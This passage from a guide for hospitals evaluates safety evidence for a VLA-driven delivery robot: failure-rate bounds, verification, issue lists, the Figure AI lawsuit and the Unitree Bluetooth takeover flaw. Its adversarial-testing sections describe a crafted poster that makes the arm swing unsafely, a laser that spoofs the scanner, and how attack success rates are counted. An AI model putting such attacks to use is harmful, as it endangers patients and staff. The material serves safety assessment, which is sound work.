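| Clean runs | 3/n | Exact bound | Failures a day that the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 5.6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| 480 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.25 |

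These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a robot with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It does not mean that the rate is below the limit with 95% probability, which also depends on what the hospital knew about the robot beforehand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, instead uses a two-sided interval, with 2.5% on each side. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a success rate of at least 83.2%, or a failure rate of up to 16.8%.

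If the robot failed 3 runs in 100, the upper limit on its failure rate is 7.6%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of three or fewer failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned controllers, gives the general formula for k failures in N runs, which in a spreadsheet is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, N−k). Under this method, a controller passes only if the upper limit, rather than the measured rate, is below the permitted rate. If the permitted rate were 5%, this robot would not qualify.

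All of this assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a drug is said to have "no serious adverse effects", readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the camera filming the robot catches only half of its dangerous arm movements, 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2% instead of 1%.

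### When 480 runs count as 480

The 480 runs include 240 with a laser aimed at the scanner and 240 with a spotlight on the arm's work area. Handovers under the spotlight provide no evidence of how well the scanner withstands a laser, so each claim is supported by at most 240 runs, and the limit is 1.2%.

The laser runs cover 12 settings (three distances in four sets of conditions), with 20 runs in each. Pooling them gives a valid limit on the average failure rate across the settings. That average is useful if the robot will meet the settings about equally often, or if there is good reason to think the setting hardly affects the result. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which pools a robot's results across tasks, acknowledges that this treats the outcomes as exchangeable, as though it did not matter which task each came from.

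Pooling runs across settings can hide one bad setting. Suppose the robot fails 10% of runs at 2 m in low sun on a damp floor and never fails anywhere else. It has a 12% chance of passing all 240 runs. The pooled limit of 1.2% would be correct, because the average failure rate is 0.8%, but a visitor who meets the robot in the bad setting faces a 10% chance of failure.

After 20 clean runs in a single setting, the failure rate there could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. If all 12 settings are clean, that limit also holds for the worst of them. It does not hold if some settings failed and the developer presents only the clean ones, because a few are likely to be clean by luck. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) handles a similar problem by dividing the 5% risk of error among all its comparisons. Dividing it among 12 settings raises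 the limit for each clean one to 24%.

Lowering the limit to 1% in all 24 laser and spotlight settings would take 7,200 runs, or 600 hours at five minutes per run. It makes more sense to do 300 runs in each of the three settings most likely to cause trouble, which takes 75 hours. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task for conclusions about individual tasks. Its own ten runs per task leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when a robot succeeds half the time.

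The number of runs may be the wrong thing to count. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects should be judged by how many objects the robot handled. Similarly, twenty drives towards the same dummy in the same dark coat are good evidence about that dummy, but as evidence about visitors in general they are closer to one trial than to twenty. *Physical AI* adds that runs can share a set-up, an operator or a continuous session. If all 480 runs used one robot, they can't show whether another robot's scanner is slightly tilted.

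### Retries and lucky streaks

The formula works only if the tester fixed the number of runs in advance and counted all of them. A robot that fails one run in five will eventually pass 20 in a row. On average this takes about 430 runs, less than a working week at five minutes each. A developer that starts again after every failure and reports only the last 20 runs would appear to show a failure rate below 13.9%, when the true rate is 20%. Developers can legitimately stop early if they choose a sequential test beforehand. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials but uses a different calculation.

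Retries within a run also matter because each one repeats the hazard to a patient's face. If the arm misses the box twice and grips it on the third try, a delivery report will record one success, but the patient was exposed to three passes of the arm.

### Rates too low to test

For a failure that could happen at any moment, the same reasoning gives a number of hours instead of a number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, the limit for performance level d, a fleet has to run for a combined 3 million hours without one. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day accumulate 584,000 hours a year and would need just over five years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or about eight years.

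The fleet would also have to test its scanners regularly, because hours without an injury do not show that every scanner still worked.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND did this calculation for self-driving cars. Demonstrating a death rate no higher than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of driving day and night with 100 cars. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish this before release. By June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven nearly that far without a human driver, 271.3 million miles, but it did so while serving the public, too late to inform the decision to start.

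### What can fill the gap

Engineers can calculate failure rates that are too low to measure directly. A manufacturer can run 100 safety relays around the clock for four months, for a total of about 300,000 hours. If none fails, the failure rate is probably below one in 100,000 hours. An engineer can then wire two of these relays in series, so that either can cut the power, and test both daily. At that failure rate, both would fail on the same day about 2.4 times in a billion hours.

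The calculation depends on the relays failing independently. If 2% of failures disable both, perhaps because the same cabinet overheats, the rate rises about eightyfold, to two in ten million hours. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft ISO report on such calculations, mentions these common-cause failures and warns users to check that constant failure rates suit their system. A worn brake, for example, may not fail at a constant rate. DGUV's *Safety of machine controls to EN ISO 13849*, from the German accident insurers' association, says engineers need only a few parameters to calculate the average failure rate of a safety-related control, but no comparable parameters exist for the weights of a VLA.

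Formal verification, another kind of evidence, is a mathematical check that software obeys a rule for every input in a given range, including inputs that no tester thought of. Current tools can't handle a network as large as a VLA. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) proposes a way around this called FEARL. A large model interprets the images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from the safety sensors and chooses the final movement, and it is the only part that is verified.

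The rule for a wheeled indoor robot was that it must not drive forwards or turn towards an obstacle detected within 0.2 m. The rule has to hold whatever numbers the large model sends, so a misleading poster or a hallucination should make no difference. The method certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the possible inputs across the simulated tasks, each with its own rules, and 77.1% for the physical robot. For inputs it did not certify, a runtime shield checks each movement and replaces unsafe ones. In 18 runs, the physical robot had no collisions with the shield on, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% with it off.

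Eighteen clean runs alone would leave a failure rate of 15% open. The case for FEARL therefore rests on the verification, and a buyer has to check what that assumed:

- The certificate is itself statistical. On the physical robot, the settings aimed for 97.6% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified range breaks the rule. A robot could spend much more than 0.5% of its time in that part of the range.
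- The sensors must be accurate. When the lidar receives no valid return from a direction, the software enters 3 m, as if the way were clear. A mirror or laser that removes the returns could hide a person without breaking any rule that the researchers verified.
- The rule has to suit the site. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.2 m in an eighth of a second, and the hospital robot needs 1.87 m to stop in time.
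- The method does not cover dangers that depend on meaning. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed near the edge of a table.

The shield can also make a robot less useful. With SmolVLA as the large model, the shield reduced the success rate in simulation from 80.1% to 68.2%.

The hospital can also reduce the amount of evidence it needs. At 0.15 m/s, a blunt part of the robot stays within the force limit for an adult's chest even if the person is against a wall, so a missed detection matters less. Limiting the number of handovers also helps. A 1% failure rate means, on average, one failed handover every two and a half days at 40 handovers a day, but one every 20 weeks at five a week. These limits need reliable enforcement, preferably by a conventional safety function.

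### Simulations, other sites and new software

A developer may offer 100,000 clean simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether many simulated runs can be combined with a few real ones to reach a valid conclusion about the real robot. The developer can measure the simulator's error by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on the real robot. If it repeats 100 of the clean simulated runs on the real robot and sees no failures, the simulator could still be missing a real failure in up to 3% of scenarios, and more simulated runs won't lower that figure. Simulation is more useful for finding which settings to test on the real robot.

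Hours from other sites should get some credit if the new site is no harder. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much for a car that has driven safely through winter and will now drive in summer. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added. A developer with a million hours in warehouses can't assume the same confidence that a hospital is no more dangerous, so those hours should count for little there.

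A total across sites can also hide how little evidence comes from one of them. Waymo (2026) reported no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, compared with about 1.2 expected from typical human drivers. But typical drivers would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time. Waymo's evidence in Atlanta is much stronger for crashes with any injury, which are more common. The company publishes its rates by city with confidence intervals, and a robot developer could do the same by type of site.

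After a software update, the count of operating hours mostly starts over. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing of its own. If the fleet of 100 robots receives a new VLA every month, each version accumulates fewer than 49,000 hours. Even a month without failures would not rule out a rate of one failure in about 16,000 hours. Hours for the conventional stop function may still count if the function is unchanged and the new model does not put more demands on it.

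Comparing two versions also takes many trials. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each version. Running both versions in identical scenarios helps, because the tester can concentrate on the scenarios where the results differ. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* uses this method and accepts a policy that is no more than five percentage points worse. That margin might be acceptable when the failure is dropped linen, but not when it is contact with a person's face.

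### Near misses and human interventions

A robot that stops 0.5 m from the test dummy in every run has done better than one that stops anywhere between 2 cm and 0.9 m away, although neither touched it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 trials when testers recorded only success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists near-collision measures among the ways to supplement road tests. These measures can't predict every accident, because a robot that occasionally fails to detect a person at all may have no near misses before its first collision.

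Human interventions are harder to interpret. If a porter presses the stop button and nobody is hurt, the robot may have been about to hit someone, or the porter may have been nervous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends judging such cases by a rule fixed in advance, and using data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The hospital should count an intervention as a failure until somebody has done this. A falling number of interventions is weak evidence of safety, because porters also step in less as they get used to a robot. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject basing safety decisions directly on the trend in how often human drivers take over.

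Salako and Muhammad also show that recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Four unnecessary stops and four missed people would both appear as "four failures", so the hospital's log should distinguish them and record the software version and conditions each time.

### What an attack success rate means

In the hospital's adversarial input tests, the robot held out scissors in 43 of 100 handovers and swung its arm dangerously in 6 of 100 beside a crafted poster. The tester put the scissors and the poster there, so neither figure is a probability of harm. If staff leave something sharp on a box once in 500 handovers, the robot will hold it out about once a month. Running more trials can't show how likely somebody is to put up such a poster, and a person who finds that it works may put up more.

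An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts each trial allows. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a chatbot study in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was allowed only one response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The 95.5% rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for π0.5 likewise allowed up to ten attempts.

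Errors in judging the results can matter as much as the number of trials. Suppose 2% of movements are unsafe, and an automated judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It will report that 6.7% of movements are unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates for each system tested.

The hospital could ask for results in this form:

*A tester with access to the weights and defences spent 40 hours designing a poster for version 4.3. With the poster in view and the safety layer on, the arm moved unsafely in 6 of 100 single attempts (95% upper limit 11.5%). Two people judged every run from video.*

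The estimate of how often anyone will try this belongs in a separate sentence, with the reasons for it.

### Questions that expose a weak number

- What counted as one trial, and what changed between trials? "We ran it again" means that the developer may have tested one situation many times.
- Who chose the number of runs, and when? The hospital should ask for the full log, including aborted runs and retries.
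- What is the upper limit in the worst single condition? A developer that has only an average may not have looked.
- How would the tester have noticed a failure? No complaints from customers is a much weaker answer than video of every run.
- How many robots, dummies, testers and days did the tests include?
- How many of the hours come from this software version, in places open to the public?
- How often did a person step in, and who decided whether the robot would have caused harm?
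- Which simulated failures also occurred on the real robot, and which real failures did the simulator miss?

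## Reading the developer's list of unresolved issues

In tests, the hospital robot held out scissors to a nurse, swung its arm near a dummy's head and braked too late when a laser interfered with its scanner. The developer will fix some of these faults before delivery and leave others, and it probably knows of more that the hospital's tests did not cover. The hospital should ask for a list of all unresolved issues, meaning every known defect, failed test or open question that remains when the developer hands over the robot.

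Every complex robot has unresolved issues. Developers find problems faster than they can safely fix them, because each fix can introduce a new fault. Retraining a vision-language-action model (VLA) means repeating every test that involves it, so a developer may reasonably leave minor faults until the next release. It may not know how to fix others. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) describes how Figure AI, an American maker of humanoids, tested version 2.5 of its Helix model in 30 homes where it had not trained the robot. The robot completed 237 of 420 household trials and failed or stalled in the other 183.

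Those 183 trials probably involve far fewer distinct problems, and a developer that has studied them can list each problem with its trigger. An operator can't tell from the 56% success rate whether the robot dropped a towel or nearly hit someone, but can tell from a good list. Such a list is also evidence that the developer tests widely and keeps honest records, because it could not write one otherwise.

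### What the FDA asks for

The most useful model comes from medical devices. In its guidance on device software, the FDA defines an anomaly as any condition that deviates from the expected behaviour, judged against users' needs, requirements, specifications, design documents or standards. An unresolved software anomaly is a defect that the maker has decided to leave in the software, for a reason based on the risk to safety and effectiveness. For each one, the FDA asks for:

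- a description;
- how the maker discovered it and, where possible, its root cause;
- an evaluation of its impact on safety and effectiveness, including how people use the device;
- the outcome of that evaluation;
- the risk-based reason for not fixing it.

Readers can easily overlook the wording about how people use the device. Suppose a status light on the hospital robot turns green while the arm is still moving. The software fault is trivial, but a nurse who trusts the light may put her hand in the arm's way. The FDA also wants manufacturers to tell users about work-arounds where appropriate.

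Like the FDA's advice on version histories, this guidance covers only medical devices and is not binding, so the hospital has to require the list in its contract and word the requirement carefully. Craven (2026), in *MedCon*, reports that Tom Peter, an FDA official, told a 2026 conference that defects are only one kind of anomaly. He said a company investigates each anomaly. If it finds a defect, it rates the risk, fixes the defect if the risk is high, and may otherwise defer the fix to a later release. If it finds no defect, it adds the anomaly to a list of known anomalies. The hospital needs this list as well as the list of unresolved defects, because when a VLA does something dangerous and the engineers find nothing wrong in the code, the developer could call the event an anomaly without a defect and leave it off the defect list.

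### What to add for a learned model

In ordinary software, the root cause might be a line of code that confuses metres with centimetres. An engineer corrects the line, and a test confirms that the fault is gone. A VLA that hands over scissors has no such line to correct. The developer may suspect that the training data contained too few examples of objects lying on boxes, but that cause is unconfirmed. Further training might fix the problem for scissors but not for needles.

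The hospital therefore asks for details that anyone can check from the outside. The entry should state which object, light, position or instruction triggers the failure, and how much each can change before the failure stops. It should give the number of failures and runs, with a separate estimate of how often the trigger will arise on site. It should also list the affected versions and any that nobody has checked.

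Each entry also needs the name of the person responsible, a deadline, the test that would close the issue, and a temporary limit on use if the risk calls for one. The test needs enough runs to make passing by luck unlikely. If a failure occurs in 3% of runs, it takes 99 runs without a failure to bring the chance of passing by luck below 5%. After retraining, the test should use objects and positions that were not in the new training data.

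The list should cover more than software defects. It should include failed adversarial and spoofing tests, even if the robot completed its task, and near misses, such as the run in which the arm passed 10 cm from a dummy's face under a spotlight. The developer should also list untested conditions and open security vulnerabilities, including those in parts it bought from other companies. If nobody has tested whether the robot detects children at 50 lux, the hospital has to decide what to do about that even though no failure has been recorded.

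### Three entries for the hospital robot

These invented entries would name real people in practice.

| | Stops at the lift | Holds out loose objects | Brakes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Waits about 15 s in front of polished lift doors with nobody in its way | Holds out scissors lying on a box to the person taking the box | Brakes took hold 1.3 s after the scanner detected a dummy, instead of 0.2 s |
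| Discovery | Trial at another hospital | Adversarial input tests | Stopping tests |
| Root cause | Navigation lidar records reflections as people | Unknown; perhaps too few training examples | Unknown; the safety controller may have restarted |
| Trigger | Closed doors with someone standing nearby | Any loose object on a flat lid | None found |
| Recurrence | 8 of 200 passes | 43 of 100 handovers with scissors; staff leave something sharp on about 1 box in 500 | 2 of 300 stops |
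| Versions affected | 4.1 to 4.3 | 4.3; nobody tested earlier ones | 4.3; earlier ones unknown |
| Safety impact | Delay; no fire door nearby | Cuts to staff or patients | A walking visitor could reach the robot before it stops |
| Outcome | Acceptable | Acceptable with a limit on use | Stops deployment |
| Reason for not fixing it yet | A filter for reflections might also remove real people | Retraining may not cure it; sloping lids remove the trigger | The developer can't reproduce it |
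| Temporary limit | None | Arm locked in its folded position; staff lift boxes off by hand | No use near people |
| Person responsible | Developer's head of navigation | Developer's head of hardware (lids); hospital's logistics manager (limit) | Developer's head of safety |
| Deadline | Version 4.4 | Six weeks; the arm stays locked until the lids pass | Before any delivery |
| Closing test | 75 passes without an unnecessary stop | 300 handovers with ten kinds of small object placed on the new lids | Cause the delay on purpose, fix it, then 450 stops without a late one |

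The hospital can accept the stops at the lift because the robot waits when in doubt and the developer has a good safety reason for not fixing the fault. The limit for the scissors makes some extra work for the nurses, but it removes the hazard as long as the arm is physically locked. A notice asking staff to keep lids clear would be much less effective, since the original problem is that a tired nurse forgets.

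The late braking is the most serious of the three issues, despite having the lowest failure rate, because the hospital accepted many of the VLA's other faults on the understanding that the scanner would stop the robot. With a reaction time of 1.3 seconds, the protective separation distance rises from 1.87 m to 4.7 m, far beyond the stop zone. At the observed rate of 2 failures in 300, a robot that stops for people 100 times a day will brake late about once every day and a half, and the data are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1%. A lower speed limit would not solve the problem, because nobody can say how long the next delay will last without knowing the cause.

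### How two minor issues become a serious one

Suppose the list contains a fourth entry. After standing still for more than ten seconds, the robot misjudges its position by up to 3 m about half the time, and the error lasts until it passes the next doorway. The developer rated this as minor because the robot stood still that long only about once a month in office trials, so the developer expected one such error every two months.

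However, the robot waits at the lift for 15 seconds on one pass in 25. If it passes the lift 40 times a day, it averages 1.6 long stops and 0.8 wrong positions a day, nearly fifty times as many as the developer expected. As in the spoofing example, a robot that is wrong about its position by 3 m can pass the next doorway at 1.0 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s, too fast to stop in time for someone who steps out just ahead and walks towards it.

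The limit on the arm protects nurses from scissors, but it could also cause wrong positions all day, because staff who lift boxes off by hand may keep the robot standing for more than ten seconds at almost every delivery. Before accepting either minor issue, the hospital should require the robot to drive at the lowest speed limit on the map after every long stop until it has confirmed its position.

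A list of 30 issues contains 435 pairs, too many to discuss one by one. It is quicker to compare the effect of each entry, and of each temporary limit, with the triggers of all the others. Here, the effect "waits about 15 seconds" meets the trigger "after standing still for more than ten seconds". This works only if the developer has recorded the triggers precisely.

### Warning signs

An empty list is the clearest warning. When the hospital's own tests found a robot handing out scissors, a developer that reports no issues either did not look for them or does not want to share what it found. The hospital can check a longer list for failures it already knows about. It can also ask for the original issue numbers, because gaps show that somebody removed entries, perhaps for good reasons that the developer can explain.

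The hospital should ask for each entry's history as well as its current status. If an issue was closed on the day new software was released, and no test report has a later date, the developer assumed that the fix worked. The developer should cite evidence for any change in severity. For example, it might lower the rating for the late braking after finding that a faulty test cable caused the delay. The old rating should stand if only the delivery date has changed.

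When an entry gives "user error" as the root cause, the investigation usually stopped too early, as the museum's explanation of the kick in Xiangyang did. A better entry explains what made the mistake easy, such as two similar buttons side by side, and what the developer could change. If people at several sites make the same mistake, the design is probably at fault.

Sometimes the developer's managers never hear about a problem. According to Craven, Jad Wafeeq, a director at the medical device maker Abbott, told the conference where Peter also spoke that companies need a no-fault way to escalate defects, so that employees report problems instead of hiding them. Wafeeq also recommends checking whether a mistake found in one place exists elsewhere in the software. The hospital can discourage reporting too if it rejects the developer with the longest list and buys from the one with the shortest,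 because that can reward a developer for looking less hard for problems.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market rapidly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, reports his allegation that in impact tests the company's F.02 robot could exert far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a robot narrowly missed an employee when it hit a refrigerator hard enough to leave a deep dent. He further alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents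 and tracking near misses, and that it removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without its safety staff's approval. The company fired him on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, citing a "change in direction".

Figure has said that it dismissed the employee for "poor performance" and will discredit his allegations in court. No court had tested any of the claims at trial by 6 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics. California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, but the employer can rebut that presumption.

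An operator can't tell who is right and doesn't need to. Gruendel's claim about skulls attracted the headlines, but even if it is true, it is incomplete evidence of risk, because many machines strong enough to do heavy work could break a bone. An operator needs to know whether, and how reliably, a safety function keeps the force within limits at the speeds the robot uses near people. The allegation about near misses matters more, because a developer that keeps no record of them cannot produce an honest list of unresolved issues. An operator considering a humanoid can ask its developer for the impact test results, the log of near misses, and the name of whoever approved the removal of a safety feature.

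The records matter more because the robots may later be destroyed, and then nobody can repeat an impact test on them. Figure AI announced in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that maintaining the F.02 fleet no longer made sense, and described how it trained robots to jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland. It said it had to protect its proprietary hardware. Someone buying the newer Figure 03 needs test results for that model in any case.

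### The Unitree Bluetooth vulnerability

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a vulnerability in Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 robot dogs. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the flaw lay in the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The encryption keys were fixed in the robots' software, so anyone who knew them could pose as an authorised user and take complete control. A compromised robot could then automatically attack other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range.

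The researchers and Unitree disagree about how the company handled the flaw. The researchers say they contacted Unitree in May, made little progress, and published because it stopped answering in July. Makris had posted the encryption keys online that month. On 29 September, Unitree said it had begun addressing the problems immediately, had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw* also reports the company's explanation that its robots work offline by default and go online only if the user allows it. Working offline is relevant to worries about data collection, but it does not protect a robot from someone nearby with a Bluetooth device.

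The researchers exposed robots to attack by publishing before the updates were out, but the owners had gone four months without a warning that would have let them protect themselves. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, recommended turning off Bluetooth and connecting the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. An issue list should contain temporary limits on use like these. Operators also have to be reachable. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police in England, who were testing a Go2, and that they ignored him.

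A public vulnerability record can supply some of the details. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists every version of the Go2's software up to 1.1.8 as affected, so an owner can check the robot's version against that number. That check is harder for two flaws in the education version of the G1 that another researcher disclosed in August 2026. An attacker within Bluetooth range can exploit one of them. Unitree had closed one related route through its cloud service in July, but in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), The Hacker News could not confirm that any software version fixes either flaw. Until a fixed version is confirmed, an operator has nothing to retest and should keep the limits in place.

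### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

European law would probably still not require the developer to report the flaw if the events of May 2025 happened today. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A demonstration by two researchers on their own robot would not meet that test.

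When the duty applies, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours, including any steps users can take. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and a final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that was running by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and the response team may do so if the manufacturer doesn't inform them in time.

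The reporting duty covers older models that are still on the market and flaws in components from other companies. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, and that a customer's complaint can start the time limit for reporting. If the hospital finds signs of an attack, it should therefore write to the developer at once and keep a dated copy. It can also voluntarily report vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses to the authorities without taking on new obligations.

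Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a policy for handling reports from researchers and a contact point for reporting vulnerabilities. They will normally have to provide security updates for at least five years. Their instructions will have to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes that requirement applicable. The rule is sensible, but it could turn an honest entry on an issue list into an admission that the robot should not be on sale. Some developers will be tempted to describe every open vulnerability as unexploitable, so the hospital should ask why they consider each one unexploitable.

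The Act's reporting requirements do not replace the developer's list. The Act deals with security, so it does not require a developer to report brakes that engage late or a robot that holds out scissors. It is debatable whether a poster that misleads a VLA exploits a "vulnerability". The mandatory reports also go to authorities and existing users, not to a hospital that is still deciding whether to buy. The contract should require prompt notice of every vulnerability that could affect movement or the safety layer, even if no one has exploited it.

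### What a developer may hold back

Developers who worry that an issue list, like the risk assessment, would reveal trade secrets can give operators a short version of each entry. To act on the entry about scissors, the hospital only has to know the trigger, the effect, the frequency and the limit, none of which would help a competitor copy the model. The independent assessor who reads the technical file can also read the full entries and confirm that the short versions are accurate.

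Liability is a more serious worry, because a written list proves that the developer knew about a problem. However, internal emails can prove the same thing, and a developer that knew and told nobody will look worse in court. Under the European Union's Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability, but that protection does not cover a list sent to a customer. The list also weakens the hospital's position, because once the hospital has read that the arm must stay locked, it can hardly blame the developer if a porter unlocks it and someone is injured. A developer could exploit this by sending 400 unranked entries so that the hospital misses the important one. The hospital should insist that each entry include a severity rating and a limit it can apply, and refuse to sign for any entry that doesn't.

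The strongest objection to a detailed list is that it helps attackers. The developer doesn't need to hide the entry about the lift, but publishing the pattern on the crafted poster would let anyone reproduce the attack. Staged disclosure mostly addresses this risk. The developer tells operators about the effect and the temporary limit immediately, and gives the technical details to the assessor. It publishes those details once operators have had time to install a fix. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets manufacturers, in justified cases, delay publishing information about a fixed vulnerability until users have been able to install the update. It also lets response teams delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances.

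Staged disclosure needs a deadline, or the first stage may never end. The contract could allow 90 days for a fix, after which the assessor tells the hospital everything it needs to decide whether to keep the robot running. Even a temporary restriction, such as turning off Bluetooth, shows an attacker where to look. The hospital should still get that instruction on the first day, because the robot can injure people. If the developer thinks even this reveals too much, it can ask the hospital to take the robot out of service without saying why, and can pay for a porter in the meantime.

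## Checking the evidence on site, deciding, and keeping it valid

The hospital now has a file of test reports, certificates and known issues, but nearly all of them come from other buildings. Before the robot goes near a patient, staff should repeat some of the tests in their own corridors, though they can't repeat them all. *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems* (2025) points out that a lack of judges and automation usually restricts acceptance tests to a subset of scenarios, which weakens any conclusion from them. The hospital should therefore concentrate on tests whose results could change with its own floor, network and staff.

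### What to repeat on site

The emergency stop is the first thing to check, because every later test depends on it. In *E‑Stop Basics*, Rainbow Robotics tells new owners of its robots to keep the stop within reach and check that it halts the robot before they drive it anywhere.

The next check is stopping distance, which depends on the load, the floor and the control system's reaction time, according to the testing company Intertek (2026). ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a free procedure for farm robots, can serve as a template. The tester drives the robot at an obstacle at least five times per set-up and records when it detects the obstacle, when it starts to brake and how much room is left. To pass, the robot must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, react within 0.5 seconds, stop at least 30 cm short and never collide. Hospital staff could measure the distance with a tape measure and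 film the robot with a phone. At 60 frames a second, the robot moves 1.7 cm between frames at full speed.

The farm procedure uses dry ground and standing dummies 1.6 to 1.8 m tall, so the hospital has to add the harder cases from its own collision criterion, such as a damp floor, a child and a person lying down. It should also add a dummy in a wheelchair, because the scanner's plane might pass beneath the footplates and hit only the thin front wheels.

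Five runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%, so on-site tests can't replace the developer's report. They can, however, reveal that the operator's robot behaves worse on the operator's floor than the robot in the report did.

For MiR mobile robots, which are common in warehouses, the *Received Product Inspection Checklist* tells the new owner to drive the robot slowly at a test object to confirm that it stops. This would reveal a dead scanner, but a robot with weak brakes would still pass at low speed, so the hospital should repeat the test at full speed. MiR's *Evaluate environment* recommends sticking matte tape on glass at scanner height and testing from several distances. It also warns that seasonal changes in daylight can affect the sensors, so if the hospital accepts the robot in June, it should repeat the test at the glass entrance in December.

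Staff test how the robot handles a lost network connection by unplugging the access point while the robot is driving and then plugging it back in. Intertek expects a robot to stop if it loses track of its position or if a sensor or its software fails, and to stay stopped until it is safe to resume. A robot that starts moving by itself when the connection returns could hit a technician crouching beside it. *Physical AI* adds that acceptance tests should check whether monitors, speed limits, backup controllers and brakes work together during a fault. One such test would cut the network while the fully loaded robot is going down a ramp.

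### The stop drill, and a robot in a hot pot restaurant

In March 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing beside a table at a restaurant in Cupertino, California, owned by the Chinese hot pot chain Haidilao. The robot had knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor a few weeks earlier, and the only damage was a few spilled sauces. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that one employee grabbed the robot from behind, two more joined in, and all three had to duck its arms.

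An employee said someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space" (The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos*). Haidilao said staff had brought the robot closer to the table, outside its usual setting, at a guest's request, and that it "was not malfunctioning or out of control" (eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026)). The two accounts are compatible. If both are right, the robot did what it was programmed to do, and the restaurant's problem was that nobody could stop it quickly.

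Reports differ on which control the staff were using. Min (2026), in *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*, describes a smartphone, while The Daily Beast mentions a remote control. eWeek suggested that the three employees either didn't know how to turn the robot off or didn't know they could.

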